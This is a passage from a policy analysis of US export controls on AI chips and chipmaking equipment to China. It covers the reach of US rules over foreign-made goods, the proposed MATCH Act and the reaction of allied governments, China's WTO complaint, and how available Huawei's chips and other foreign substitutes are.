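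There is no public sign that the administration sought the consent of allied governments before it relaxed the rules, so the decisions were unilateral in the everyday sense. Whether the Act treats them that way is less clear, because Congress warned in section 4811(6) about unilateral controls, and permission to sell is not a control. The licence requirement for AI chips was unilateral both before and after the H200 decision. If anything, granting more licences is consistent with the advice that the United States limit its use of unilateral controls.

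The reasons for that advice support the same conclusion. The two problems that Casey traces, backfilling and lost American revenue, do not arise when the United States allows more of its own sales.

The decisions are harder to reconcile with the Act's provisions on seeking other governments' cooperation and consistent enforcement. The US has a weaker case for asking the Netherlands to give up equipment sales to China if Washington is taking a share of Nvidia's revenue from China. But the Act does not require consultation before every change of licensing policy, and no ally had a chip control that the H200 decision could undercut.

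Loosening the equipment controls would be different. Suppose the United States allowed Applied Materials to sell a deposition machine to a Chinese factory while Japan still refused licences for similar Japanese machines. Japan would bear the cost of a policy that the United States had asked it to adopt and had since abandoned. Under the Act, the American decision would still not be a unilateral control, but it would be hard to reconcile with a duty to seek consistent enforcement.

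### The affiliates rule and its suspension

The next change applied to companies on US restricted lists, whatever they bought. Until September 2025, a subsidiary did not automatically face the same licence requirement as its parent on the Entity List. On 29 September BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. BIS wanted to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The rule affected chips because many Chinese chip companies were on the list.

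The Affiliates Rule also applied to companies in allied countries, such as Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) reports that BIS gave certain companies in friendly countries, and some joint ventures, temporary relief until 28 November. The relief gave them time to adjust, but the allies had no general equivalent of the Entity List to which they could have added a similar ownership test.

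BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026. In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China agreed to suspend the worldwide export controls on rare earths it had announced in October. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium and other materials to American users and their suppliers around the world.

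Allied companies benefited from both halves of this bargain, but their governments were not parties to it. The United States adopted the control without them, then suspended it through an agreement with the country it was meant to restrict. This bargain would have been harder to strike if the allies had adopted matching rules, because the United States could not have suspended those rules for them.

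### Remote use of chips by Chinese companies

A Chinese company can rent time on AI chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, without any chip entering China. A commenter raised this problem in 2023 and warned that even members of the Wassenaar Arrangement might sell China access to their supercomputers unless governments adopted a common control. BIS said it shared the concern and was considering how to respond.

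The response took three years. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a gap in the May 2026 guidance, which covered chips going to a Chinese-owned company abroad but not chips in a data centre that a Malaysian or Japanese company owns and rents to Chinese customers.

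No ally is known to have adopted a matching rule by early December 2026, though two weeks is too soon to expect one. Matching the rule is also harder than matching equipment controls, partly because most export laws cover goods, software and technology, while renting out computing power is a service. BIS avoids this problem by making the chip's licence depend on how the data centre uses the chip. A country that makes no AI chips is less able to do the same, unless it controls chip imports or regulates its data centres directly.

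Malaysia, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, has come closest to matching part of the chip controls. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. The rule addresses smuggling and resale but does not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting computing power to a Chinese customer.

### The measures compared

In the table, "mixed" means allies matched some of a measure's main restrictions but not others. None of the measures is multilateral, because no regime has adopted the chip controls or the full set of equipment controls.

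| Measure | AI chips and memory | Chipmaking equipment | Matching action by allies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, October 2022 | Licences for sales to China above a performance threshold | Licences for listed machines, supplies to advanced factories and American staff | None at first; Dutch and Japanese equipment rules in 2023 | Unilateral when issued; equipment part later mixed |
| Dutch and Japanese rules, 2023–24 | No equivalent of the US control | Lithography, deposition, etching, inspection and other machines | Adopted after an understanding with Washington | Plurilateral |
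| US chip rule, October 2023 | More processors and dozens more countries | Not the main subject | None | Unilateral |
| US equipment rule, October 2023 | Not the main subject | A longer list, including older immersion lithography machines | Partial overlap; Dutch control on the older machines in 2024 | Mixed |
| US rule with exception for equivalent controls, September 2024 | AI chips left out | Selected advanced machines, with quantum and other technologies | Several governments acted first | Plurilateral |
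| US rules, December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | 24 more types of machine | Some on equipment; none on memory | Mixed |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of chips and model weights | Not covered | None; BIS never enforced it | Unilateral |
| Decisions on the H20 and H200, 2025–26 | Tighter, then looser, licensing for China | Not covered | None | Unilateral decisions about a unilateral control |
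| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Applied through ownership of the buyer | Applied through ownership of the buyer | None; suspended by agreement with China | Unilateral |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres serving Chinese companies | Not covered | None known | Unilateral |

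## US rules on foreign-made goods and the consent of allies

In December 2024, BIS could restrict memory chips from South Korean factories without South Korea's agreement because US export rules cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain enough American content. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts.

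### American parts in foreign goods

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product normally comes under US licensing when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Content is "controlled" only if it would need a US licence when shipped on its own to the same destination.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a $10 million deposition machine to a factory in Shanghai. The machine contains $4 million of American parts, but only $2 million of them would need a licence for China. The controlled parts make up 20 percent of the machine's price, so the sale needs no US licence. If BIS then adds another of the American parts, worth $1 million, to its control list, the share rises to 30 percent and the sale needs a licence. The company can avoid this requirement by buying that part from a Japanese supplier.

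BIS can also lower the threshold to zero for a particular product, so that a single controlled American part makes the product subject to US export rules. It did this in 2023 for one class of Dutch lithography machine.

### A Chinese chip from a Taiwanese factory

Counting American components does little to restrict chips, because a finished chip contains almost none. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap. The rule dates from 1959 and now has several versions, each of which combines a test of how the product was made with a test of its destination or recipient.

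Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI processor and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it. No American company takes part, and the chips never enter the United States. The factory would work through these steps before shipping them to China:

1. It checks for American content and finds too little for the de minimis rule to apply. The machines on the factory floor do not count as content.
2. It considers how it made the chip. The chip meets the production test if any equipment essential to making or testing it is itself a direct product of certain American technology or software. An etching machine from California qualifies, and so does a machine that a Japanese company built with American technology.
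3. It compares the chip's performance with the US threshold for AI chips. This one exceeds it.
4. It looks up the destination. China is covered, so the factory must ask BIS for a licence.

A less powerful chip for an ordinary Chinese buyer would need no licence. The factory would need one to sell even a modest chip to Huawei, because BIS applies a stricter version of the rule to certain companies on the Entity List. The factory would also need a licence to deliver the Shenzhen company's AI processors to a data centre in Malaysia, because BIS has applied the rule to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries since October 2023.

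BIS can enforce its rules in Taiwan, where it has no police, by cutting off the American spare parts, software and engineers that a chip factory cannot run without for long. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the same threat to ASML and Tokyo Electron, which could also face fines and the seizure of assets.

Compliance also depends on the factory knowing its customer. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC learned that chips it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched those in a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that their most advanced processors were controlled AI chips unless a trusted designer or packaging company was involved or the transistor count was low enough.

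### From Huawei to chipmaking equipment

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to Huawei, but TSMC kept making the chips Huawei designed. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips from other designers, so in August BIS extended the rule to any item made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. BIS exempted no country, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Taiwan added Huawei to its own blacklist only in June 2025, nearly five years later.

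After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS wrote versions of its rule on foreign-made goods for Russia and Belarus, and exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls. A German exporter, for instance, applied to German officials and did not need a US licence. The exemption gave allies a reason to adopt controls and let them regulate their own companies' exports.

In October 2022 BIS returned to the Huawei model, issuing a chip rule that exempted no allies. The rule included separate foreign direct product rules for AI chips, for goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. But BIS did not write a version for foreign-made chipmaking equipment, so the US government had to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments over their companies' machines.

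BIS wrote that version in December 2024 with a very broad production test. A foreign machine could meet the test merely because it contained a chip made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so few toolmakers could avoid the rule by changing suppliers.

The exemption for about thirty countries removed most of the rule's practical effect on the largest foreign toolmakers. It applied to Japan, most of the European Union, including the Netherlands, and several other close partners. Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt, so companies exporting the covered machines from those places needed US licences.

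Countries could be exempt without having copied every new American control when the rule took effect. BIS could also remove a country later, because it had signed no agreement preventing this. The Dutch government could license ASML's exports itself, but it knew that Washington could take the exemption away. BIS exempted no country from the rule on high-bandwidth memory.

### A wide-reaching control without agreement

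The US rules on foreign-made goods are unilateral because the US government alone writes them and decides on licences. But they can stop sales from many countries, and without them each of those countries' governments would have to agree to stop the sales.

US control over foreign-made goods gives BIS a serious argument under the 2018 Act. Congress preferred multilateral controls because they leave a buyer with fewer other suppliers. If every factory able to make a leading AI chip depends on American machines, a US rule immediately does the same. The warning in section 4811(6) about items "widely available from foreign sources" also becomes much less relevant, because the foreign sources need US licences too. Congress does not object to this type of rule in principle, since a 2024 statute on Iran requires one.

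The reply is that Congress asked for cooperation from governments. Section 4811(4) concerns controls that other governments adopt and enforce, and section 4812(b)(3) requires the President to seek those governments' help. A Taiwanese factory that refuses an order for fear of losing American spare parts is complying with US law, but Taiwan's government has not thereby agreed to the restriction.

A control is easier to enforce when the host government has adopted it, because that government can search a warehouse, question a dealer and prosecute a smuggler. BIS has few officers abroad and generally needs the host government's permission to inspect anything. Foreign companies can also escape US rules by designing American technology out of their products, but a Dutch company cannot escape a Dutch control by changing its suppliers.

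The effectiveness argument for unilateral rules is strong for AI chips as long as every leading factory needs American machines. It is weaker for equipment because ASML and Tokyo Electron can more easily redesign their products, although the test BIS wrote in 2024 makes that harder. The opposing argument fits the statutory text better, but the duty to seek cooperation does not stop BIS from applying an American rule in the meantime. Exemptions combine the two approaches because an ally that adopts its own control regains authority over its exporters.

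### The MATCH Act's timetable

Until now, the executive branch has decided how long to wait for allies and whom to exempt. ChinaTalk concludes that Congress now thinks the allies' grace period is over, and the MATCH Act would replace that period with a deadline.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with sponsors from both parties. The Commerce and State departments, working with the Energy and Defense departments, would have to follow this schedule:

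- On enactment, they start asking the governments of "allied supplier countries" to adopt the controls.
- By day 60, they give Congress a list of the machines and factories concerned.
- By day 90, they brief Congress on which governments have not acted and what incentives might persuade them.
- By day 150, they either certify that every supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that have not. Unless they can certify them all, they must extend US controls to equipment from the countries they name.

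The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if they certified that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.

The term "allied supplier country" covers any country that makes the relevant equipment and is not a "country of concern" such as China or Russia. Singapore could therefore qualify even though it has no defence treaty with the United States.

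To avoid the extension, a government would have to refuse licences for listed machines going anywhere in China. It would also have to block nearly all supplies and servicing for factories that make advanced chips or belong to certain Chinese companies, including Huawei. The bill exempts chip factories that foreign companies already own in China, such as those of South Korean manufacturers, as long as they remain foreign-owned.

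The minimum list of machines includes every deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machine, regardless of its accuracy, so the Dutch government could no longer choose which of these machines to restrict. Officials could add other equipment if no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed one item, a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools.

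If a government missed the deadline, BIS would have to use the methods it developed for Huawei and for chipmaking equipment. The bill lowers the de minimis threshold to zero and covers machines containing chips made with American technology or equipment. Officials must presume that a machine's chips were made this way. BIS could also restrict the American components that foreign toolmakers need.

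One clause would make BIS require licences for servicing at the listed Chinese factories unless the agencies could certify every supplier country. The clause does not limit this requirement to countries that missed the deadline. Read literally, it could subject engineers from a fully compliant country to US licensing because another government had refused to comply. Another clause would then allow, but not require, the agencies to lift the controls for goods exported from the compliant country.

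The bill leaves US agencies some discretion. An ally may use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", and the agencies decide whether its policies qualify. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could interpret the phrase generously. But if it lifted US controls for an ally and later found that the ally had materially weakened its own, it would have to restore the US controls within 60 days. The Dutch government would therefore in effect be licensing its exporters under US supervision.

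In June, Baumgartner offered a softer version as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Provision | House bill, April | Proposed amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Treatment of licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
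| Allies' part in choosing the machines | None stated | Consultation |
| Notice to foreign toolmakers | None stated | BIS writes to their chief executives |

A presumption of denial allows exceptions, and consultation would involve allies before Washington settled the list. The letters would be less accommodating, since BIS would write directly to the heads of foreign companies about their duties under American law and the penalties for breaking it.

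Under another clause, nothing in the amendment directs officials to enact "unilateral controls or licensing policies" when an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. A plausible reading is that Baumgartner wanted to keep American companies from facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors. This seems more likely than reading the clause alone, which would seem to cancel the main threat, since the agencies are to extend US controls when an ally's rules fall short. Press accounts of the negotiations in November and December still gave the deadline as 150 days, which suggests that the longer period had not replaced it.

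### The sponsors' case

Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who leads the effort in the Senate, argues that existing controls are a patchwork of restrictions on named companies, which China evades through front companies. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, released by Rep. Baumgartner's office, Ricketts also objects to backfilling by allied toolmakers, saying that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last".

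Countrywide controls would address the problem of front companies, because a seller would need a licence whichever company placed the order. Identical rules for all suppliers would address the complaint about competition. The sponsors also want to stop Dutch and Japanese engineers from servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories, which Americans already need a licence to do. Sen. Ricketts's office (2026) lists five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC, whose factories would lose foreign equipment, servicing and technical support.

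The sponsors present the deadline as an aid to diplomacy. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, describes it as leverage, with unilateral controls to follow if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" in time. The April text is stricter than this suggests. An ally making progress could get one extension, but after that only full adoption, or something with the same effect, would prevent American controls.

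The sponsors have some reason to think pressure works. The Dutch government listed more lithography machines in September 2024, after BIS had claimed authority over them. But the earlier negotiations suggest that 150 days is very short. After the three governments reached their understanding in late January 2023, Japan's rule took almost six months to come into force and the Dutch rule took just over seven. Both would have missed the deadline even though the two governments had already agreed to act. Both would have met it with the full extension, the Dutch by about three weeks.

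### The reaction in Europe

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far", as Stan reports from Reuters. Members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

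The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake. China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. A company facing that loss would oppose the bill whatever its effect on China, but ASML's prediction about Chinese competitors could still be right.

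By the end of November the dispute had spread beyond the Netherlands. After EU trade ministers met on 30 November, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that controls between allies should be "agreed, not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that he also called the EU's existing controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage".

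That claim does not really answer Ricketts. European officials may be stopping every unlicensed shipment of the machines on their lists. But the American sponsors are complaining about machines not on those lists, sales that European governments license, and repairs. The underlying disagreement is over how much of China's chip industry the controls should restrict, and better enforcement would not resolve it.

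France was more guarded. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said after the meeting, "Of course we are worried," and added that France wanted to discuss the bill and would wait to see what Congress decided. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, quotes him and lists Germany, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden among the governments that backed the Dutch. Germany has an industrial interest because ASML buys essential components from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined the meeting by video.

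The EU shares the American security objective but warns against coercive measures, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). Šefčovič offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) indicates that the Commission was also considering how to respond if the bill passed. Since 2023 the EU has had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. Using it against the United States would be a serious escalation between governments with similar aims toward China.

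CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* likewise finds that the bill's breadth and its approach to diplomacy raise serious questions for European allies. The approach is risky because it gives the Dutch government a reason to resist controls it might otherwise have adopted. Dutch ministers could defend the 2023 rules at home as their own judgment about Dutch security, which would be harder to do with a rule adopted just before a US deadline.

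As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law. 葉 reports that Congress was trying to include it in the defence authorisation act for the 2027 fiscal year and hold a final vote before the year-end recess. A senior European official quoted in the same report said the White House had told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's own initiative. The White House thereby distanced itself somewhat from the proposal, without promising to veto a defence bill that contained it.

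Support in Congress had grown for reasons that had little to do with Dutch machines. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, Reuters reported. Lawmakers angry about American chips took up several bills at once, including one whose costs would fall largely on European and Japanese companies.

### Why acceptance abroad affects results

The Congressional Research Service has said that export controls must be seen as legitimate abroad to work. This is partly because customs officers in allied countries have a reason to inspect suspicious shipments if they regard a US rule as Dutch or Malaysian policy too. If their government has denounced the rule, BIS may learn of a shipment only after it has reached China.

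The Siberian gas pipeline dispute of 1982 showed that, although American technology gave the United States power over foreign companies, it could not easily maintain a ban when those companies' own governments ordered them to break it. The Reagan administration had barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline to western Europe, and that June it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The British and French governments, which wanted the pipeline, ordered companies in their countries to honour their contracts. Washington penalised some of those companies, then lifted the restrictions in November.

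The chip controls have not met that kind of resistance. TSMC obeyed the Huawei rule, and no allied government ordered its companies to defy the October 2022 rule. Sjoerdsma plans to ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act, which is a much milder step than ordering ASML to ignore it. Allies also have more reason to worry about China's military than European governments had to fear a gas pipeline they were paying for. So a US rule can work without formal consent as long as foreign governments tolerate it.

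An ally's toleration of US rules is less useful for equipment than for chips. A factory either ships an AI processor or does not, but a lithography machine can stay in use for decades and needs regular repairs, spare parts and software updates. To restrict that support, BIS would need to know what Dutch engineers were doing inside Chinese factories, which the Dutch authorities are much better placed to find out. A government that had adopted the restriction willingly would probably share more of that information.

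### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

In December 2022, China requested consultations with the United States over the chip rules, the first step in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute. The complaint relies in part on two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires a member to treat all other members the same, and Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports other than taxes and duties, including restrictions that operate through licences. A licensing policy that singles out China for refusal appears to conflict with both articles unless an exception applies.

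The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies, so no WTO panel can review that decision. It told China that the chip controls were a matter of national security that WTO dispute settlement could not resolve.

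Several panels have rejected that reading. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could examine whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to it. Three days before China filed its complaint, other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that the circumstances did not amount to such an emergency. The United States rejected those rulings.

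If a panel heard the chip case, the American defence would be stronger than it was for steel. BIS justified the rules by citing weapons design and the modernisation of China's armed forces, and AI chips have clear military uses. The clause on supplying a military establishment might also cover chips that reach the army through a civilian company. It would apply less naturally to a control meant to preserve an American lead in commercial computing, which is how Jake Sullivan described part of the policy in 2022.

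The dispute is not known to have gone beyond consultations, and a ruling would probably change little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. China can still use the case to argue that the controls break trade rules.

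The Dutch and Japanese governments have no obvious interest in a Chinese victory. Their own equipment controls also restrict exports, so they would need the same Article XXI exception if China challenged them. A narrow reading of that exception would endanger controls those governments adopted willingly and do little about the American pressure they object to.

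## Foreign availability and the results of controlling alone

An ally's refusal to copy a US export control does harm only if a seller beyond the reach of US rules can supply the buyer with a substitute. Export lawyers call this foreign availability. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(6), the substitute must be both comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity.

### The assessment procedure

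The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had a procedure for assessing foreign availability since long before 2018, set out in part 768 of the EAR, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Anyone can start it by sending BIS evidence of a foreign substitute, such as a catalogue, a sales receipt or an eyewitness account of the machine in operation. The government's technical advisory committees and the Secretary of Commerce can also start it. BIS then gathers evidence from industry, other departments and the intelligence agencies, and makes a recommendation. If a company made the request, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide.

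Part 768 defines comparable quality and sufficient quantity more exactly than the Act does. A substitute is of comparable quality if it has the characteristics in the control list entry and resembles the American item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. For China, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, regardless of civilian demand, so that American sales would not add significantly to its military potential.

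If the Secretary finds that foreign availability exists, BIS has to lift the national security control or grant the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months. The President can extend it by up to twelve more, but the government must use the time to negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the supply. When the talks end, BIS may keep the control only to the extent that the talks succeeded. The older regulation thus lets the United States keep an ineffective control for at most eighteen months while it seeks the other government's cooperation. Section 4813(a)(6) requires a mechanism of this kind but does not describe one.

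AI chips are largely outside this procedure because Part 768 applies only to the extent that BIS controls an item for national security, and the 2022 chip controls are based on regional stability. The procedure may cover chipmaking equipment, because in 2023 BIS moved the newly controlled machines into older entries such as 3B001, which already carried national security controls. In 2018, Congress required a process for any item controlled under the Act, regardless of the reason for the control.

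BIS has not rewritten part 768 to match. In June 2026 the regulation still cited the repealed 1979 Act and provided for consultations with the defunct CoCom. It also still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members since 2004, as "controlled countries" alongside China and North Korea.

### The etching machines of 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the procedure for chipmaking equipment at least once. In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association for the industry's suppliers, asked BIS to assess plasma dry etching machines, which use an electrically charged gas to cut patterns into a wafer. Wassenaar's members had agreed to control these machines, and BIS examined those designed for features of 65 nanometres or less. SEMI claimed that buyers in China could get comparable machines from a Chinese manufacturer.

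BIS opened the assessment that September. Its staff visited the manufacturer and a Chinese factory using one of the machines. The following February, BIS announced in a Federal Register notice (2015) that the Chinese machines were good enough and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective. It sent the State Department a proposal for Wassenaar to drop the entry. Later that year, BIS made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers.

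This control failed even though it was multilateral, because the substitute came from the target country itself, so no agreement with Japan or the Netherlands could have made it work. *Export Controls and the Meaning of National Security* (Wolf, 2023) reproduces Wassenaar's own test for such cases. The test covers foreign availability only "outside Participating States", so a Japanese machine would not count against a Wassenaar control, though it would count against an American one.

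BIS does not appear to have published an assessment of AI chips, or of the machines it has controlled since 2022. Anyone applying the Act's tests to them has to rely on estimates from researchers, companies and Congress.

### AI chips in 2022 and 2026

In October 2022 the United States had a strong case that no foreign substitute existed. Nvidia was starting to ship the H100, which scores just under 16,000 on the scale BIS uses for AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910, launched in 2019, scored 4,096, below the control's threshold of 4,800, and Huawei had lost its manufacturer when TSMC stopped supplying it in 2020. Biren, a Shanghai company, had announced a faster processor two months before the rule, but it too relied on TSMC, so the American rule on foreign-made goods could stop its production.

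Four years later China has a substantial AI chip industry. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of its B300. Given the differences in both number and speed, the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will have roughly 25 times the total computing power of Huawei's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

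Whether the Ascend 950 is "comparable" depends on which American chip it is compared with. At half the speed of an H100, it has a performance score of about 8,000, well above the original threshold. It could therefore count as a substitute for the weaker chips on the control list, though not for the B300. BIS could lift the control only on chips that Huawei can match, which would help Nvidia's H20 much more than its H200, which computes as fast as the H100.

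The gap may also be widening. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. This forecast relied on plans Huawei published in 2025, but Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, so seventeen may be too high.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary even more. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party into how the party obtains chipmaking equipment, collected several for 2025. The US government estimated no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, press reports gave the equivalent of 250,000 of the leading model, and one analysis gave 800,000. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year.

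The analysis with the highest figure predicted a drop to around 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. That is a fifth of Somala and Bye's current estimate. The two figures may not count the same chips, but forecasts of Huawei's production are clearly unreliable. Every estimate still puts Huawei far behind.

A high market share does not show that Chinese suppliers can meet demand. If Nvidia can sell very little in China, they could win 90 percent of the market while their customers went without most of the chips they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of that share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced in September 2026 that Ascend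 chips now outsold Nvidia's in China.

Huawei's own statements suggest that this is happening. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), the company cannot yet meet demand and plans hardly any exports. This is better evidence than Huawei's claim to have overtaken Nvidia, because a company has little reason to invent a shortage of its own product at a sales conference. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei based the Nvidia claim on its own data and conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

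Huawei's chips could still meet the quantity test in part 768, because the test counts only military needs. China's government could give its armed forces priority for 1.5 million chips, which is probably more than they can use. On that reading, the control is already ineffective. But if its purpose is to keep the US lead in computing as large as possible, as Jake Sullivan proposed in 2022, the relevant quantity is demand across the whole Chinese economy, which Huawei cannot meet. BIS has justified the chip controls mainly by the chips' military uses, but the evidence that the controls work is mostly about China's total computing power.

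That evidence also reflects more than American action. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's output. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes weak software as another handicap and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

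The United States used its own rules to cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and to restrict South Korean memory, but it needed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China. If the Dutch had licensed those machines, Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips might now be much better and more numerous, and the American chip control would achieve less. The success of the unilateral control on chips therefore depends partly on a shared control on machines.

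*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the United States had more than 70 percent of the world's installed AI computing power in 2025. That lead is partly the result of enormous American spending, which would have put the country ahead even without export controls.

Smuggling narrows the gap a little. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Smugglers would also try to evade a multilateral control, though more governments would enforce it.

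### Who could sell China the machines

The availability of substitutes for chipmaking equipment varies by production step. The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together sell 80 to 85 percent of such equipment worldwide. The table shows the main competitors at each step. It leaves out many smaller firms, and a company listed under a step may not make every machine that step requires.

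| Step | Main US suppliers | Foreign suppliers in October 2022 | After the Dutch and Japanese controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing patterns (lithography) | None | ASML; Canon and Nikon, mainly for older chips | ASML's best immersion machines blocked; older ones still sold to most factories |
| Coating wafers with light-sensitive material and developing it | None of the three | Tokyo Electron | Japanese licence needed for listed types |
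| Etching | Lam, Applied | Tokyo Electron; some Chinese firms | Japanese licence needed for listed types; Chinese supply unaffected |
| Depositing thin films | Applied, Lam | Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Japanese or Dutch licence needed for listed types |
| Cleaning | Lam | Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms | Japanese licence needed for listed types |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied | Tokyo Electron in some product lines | Japanese licence needed for listed types; Dutch controls added in 2025 |

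In October 2022, a Chinese factory could buy at least some of its machines for every step of chipmaking from non-US suppliers. American companies were strongest in inspection and measurement, and in certain specialised deposition tools. No American company made lithography machines, so the United States had no sales of its own to block there.

The allied controls closed part of this gap by covering listed machines that are useful mainly for advanced chips. Many other machines work equally well on old and new designs, and Tokyo Electron and ASML could usually keep selling these, even to factories that American companies needed a licence to supply. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some sales to particular customers, but much less broadly than the United States does.

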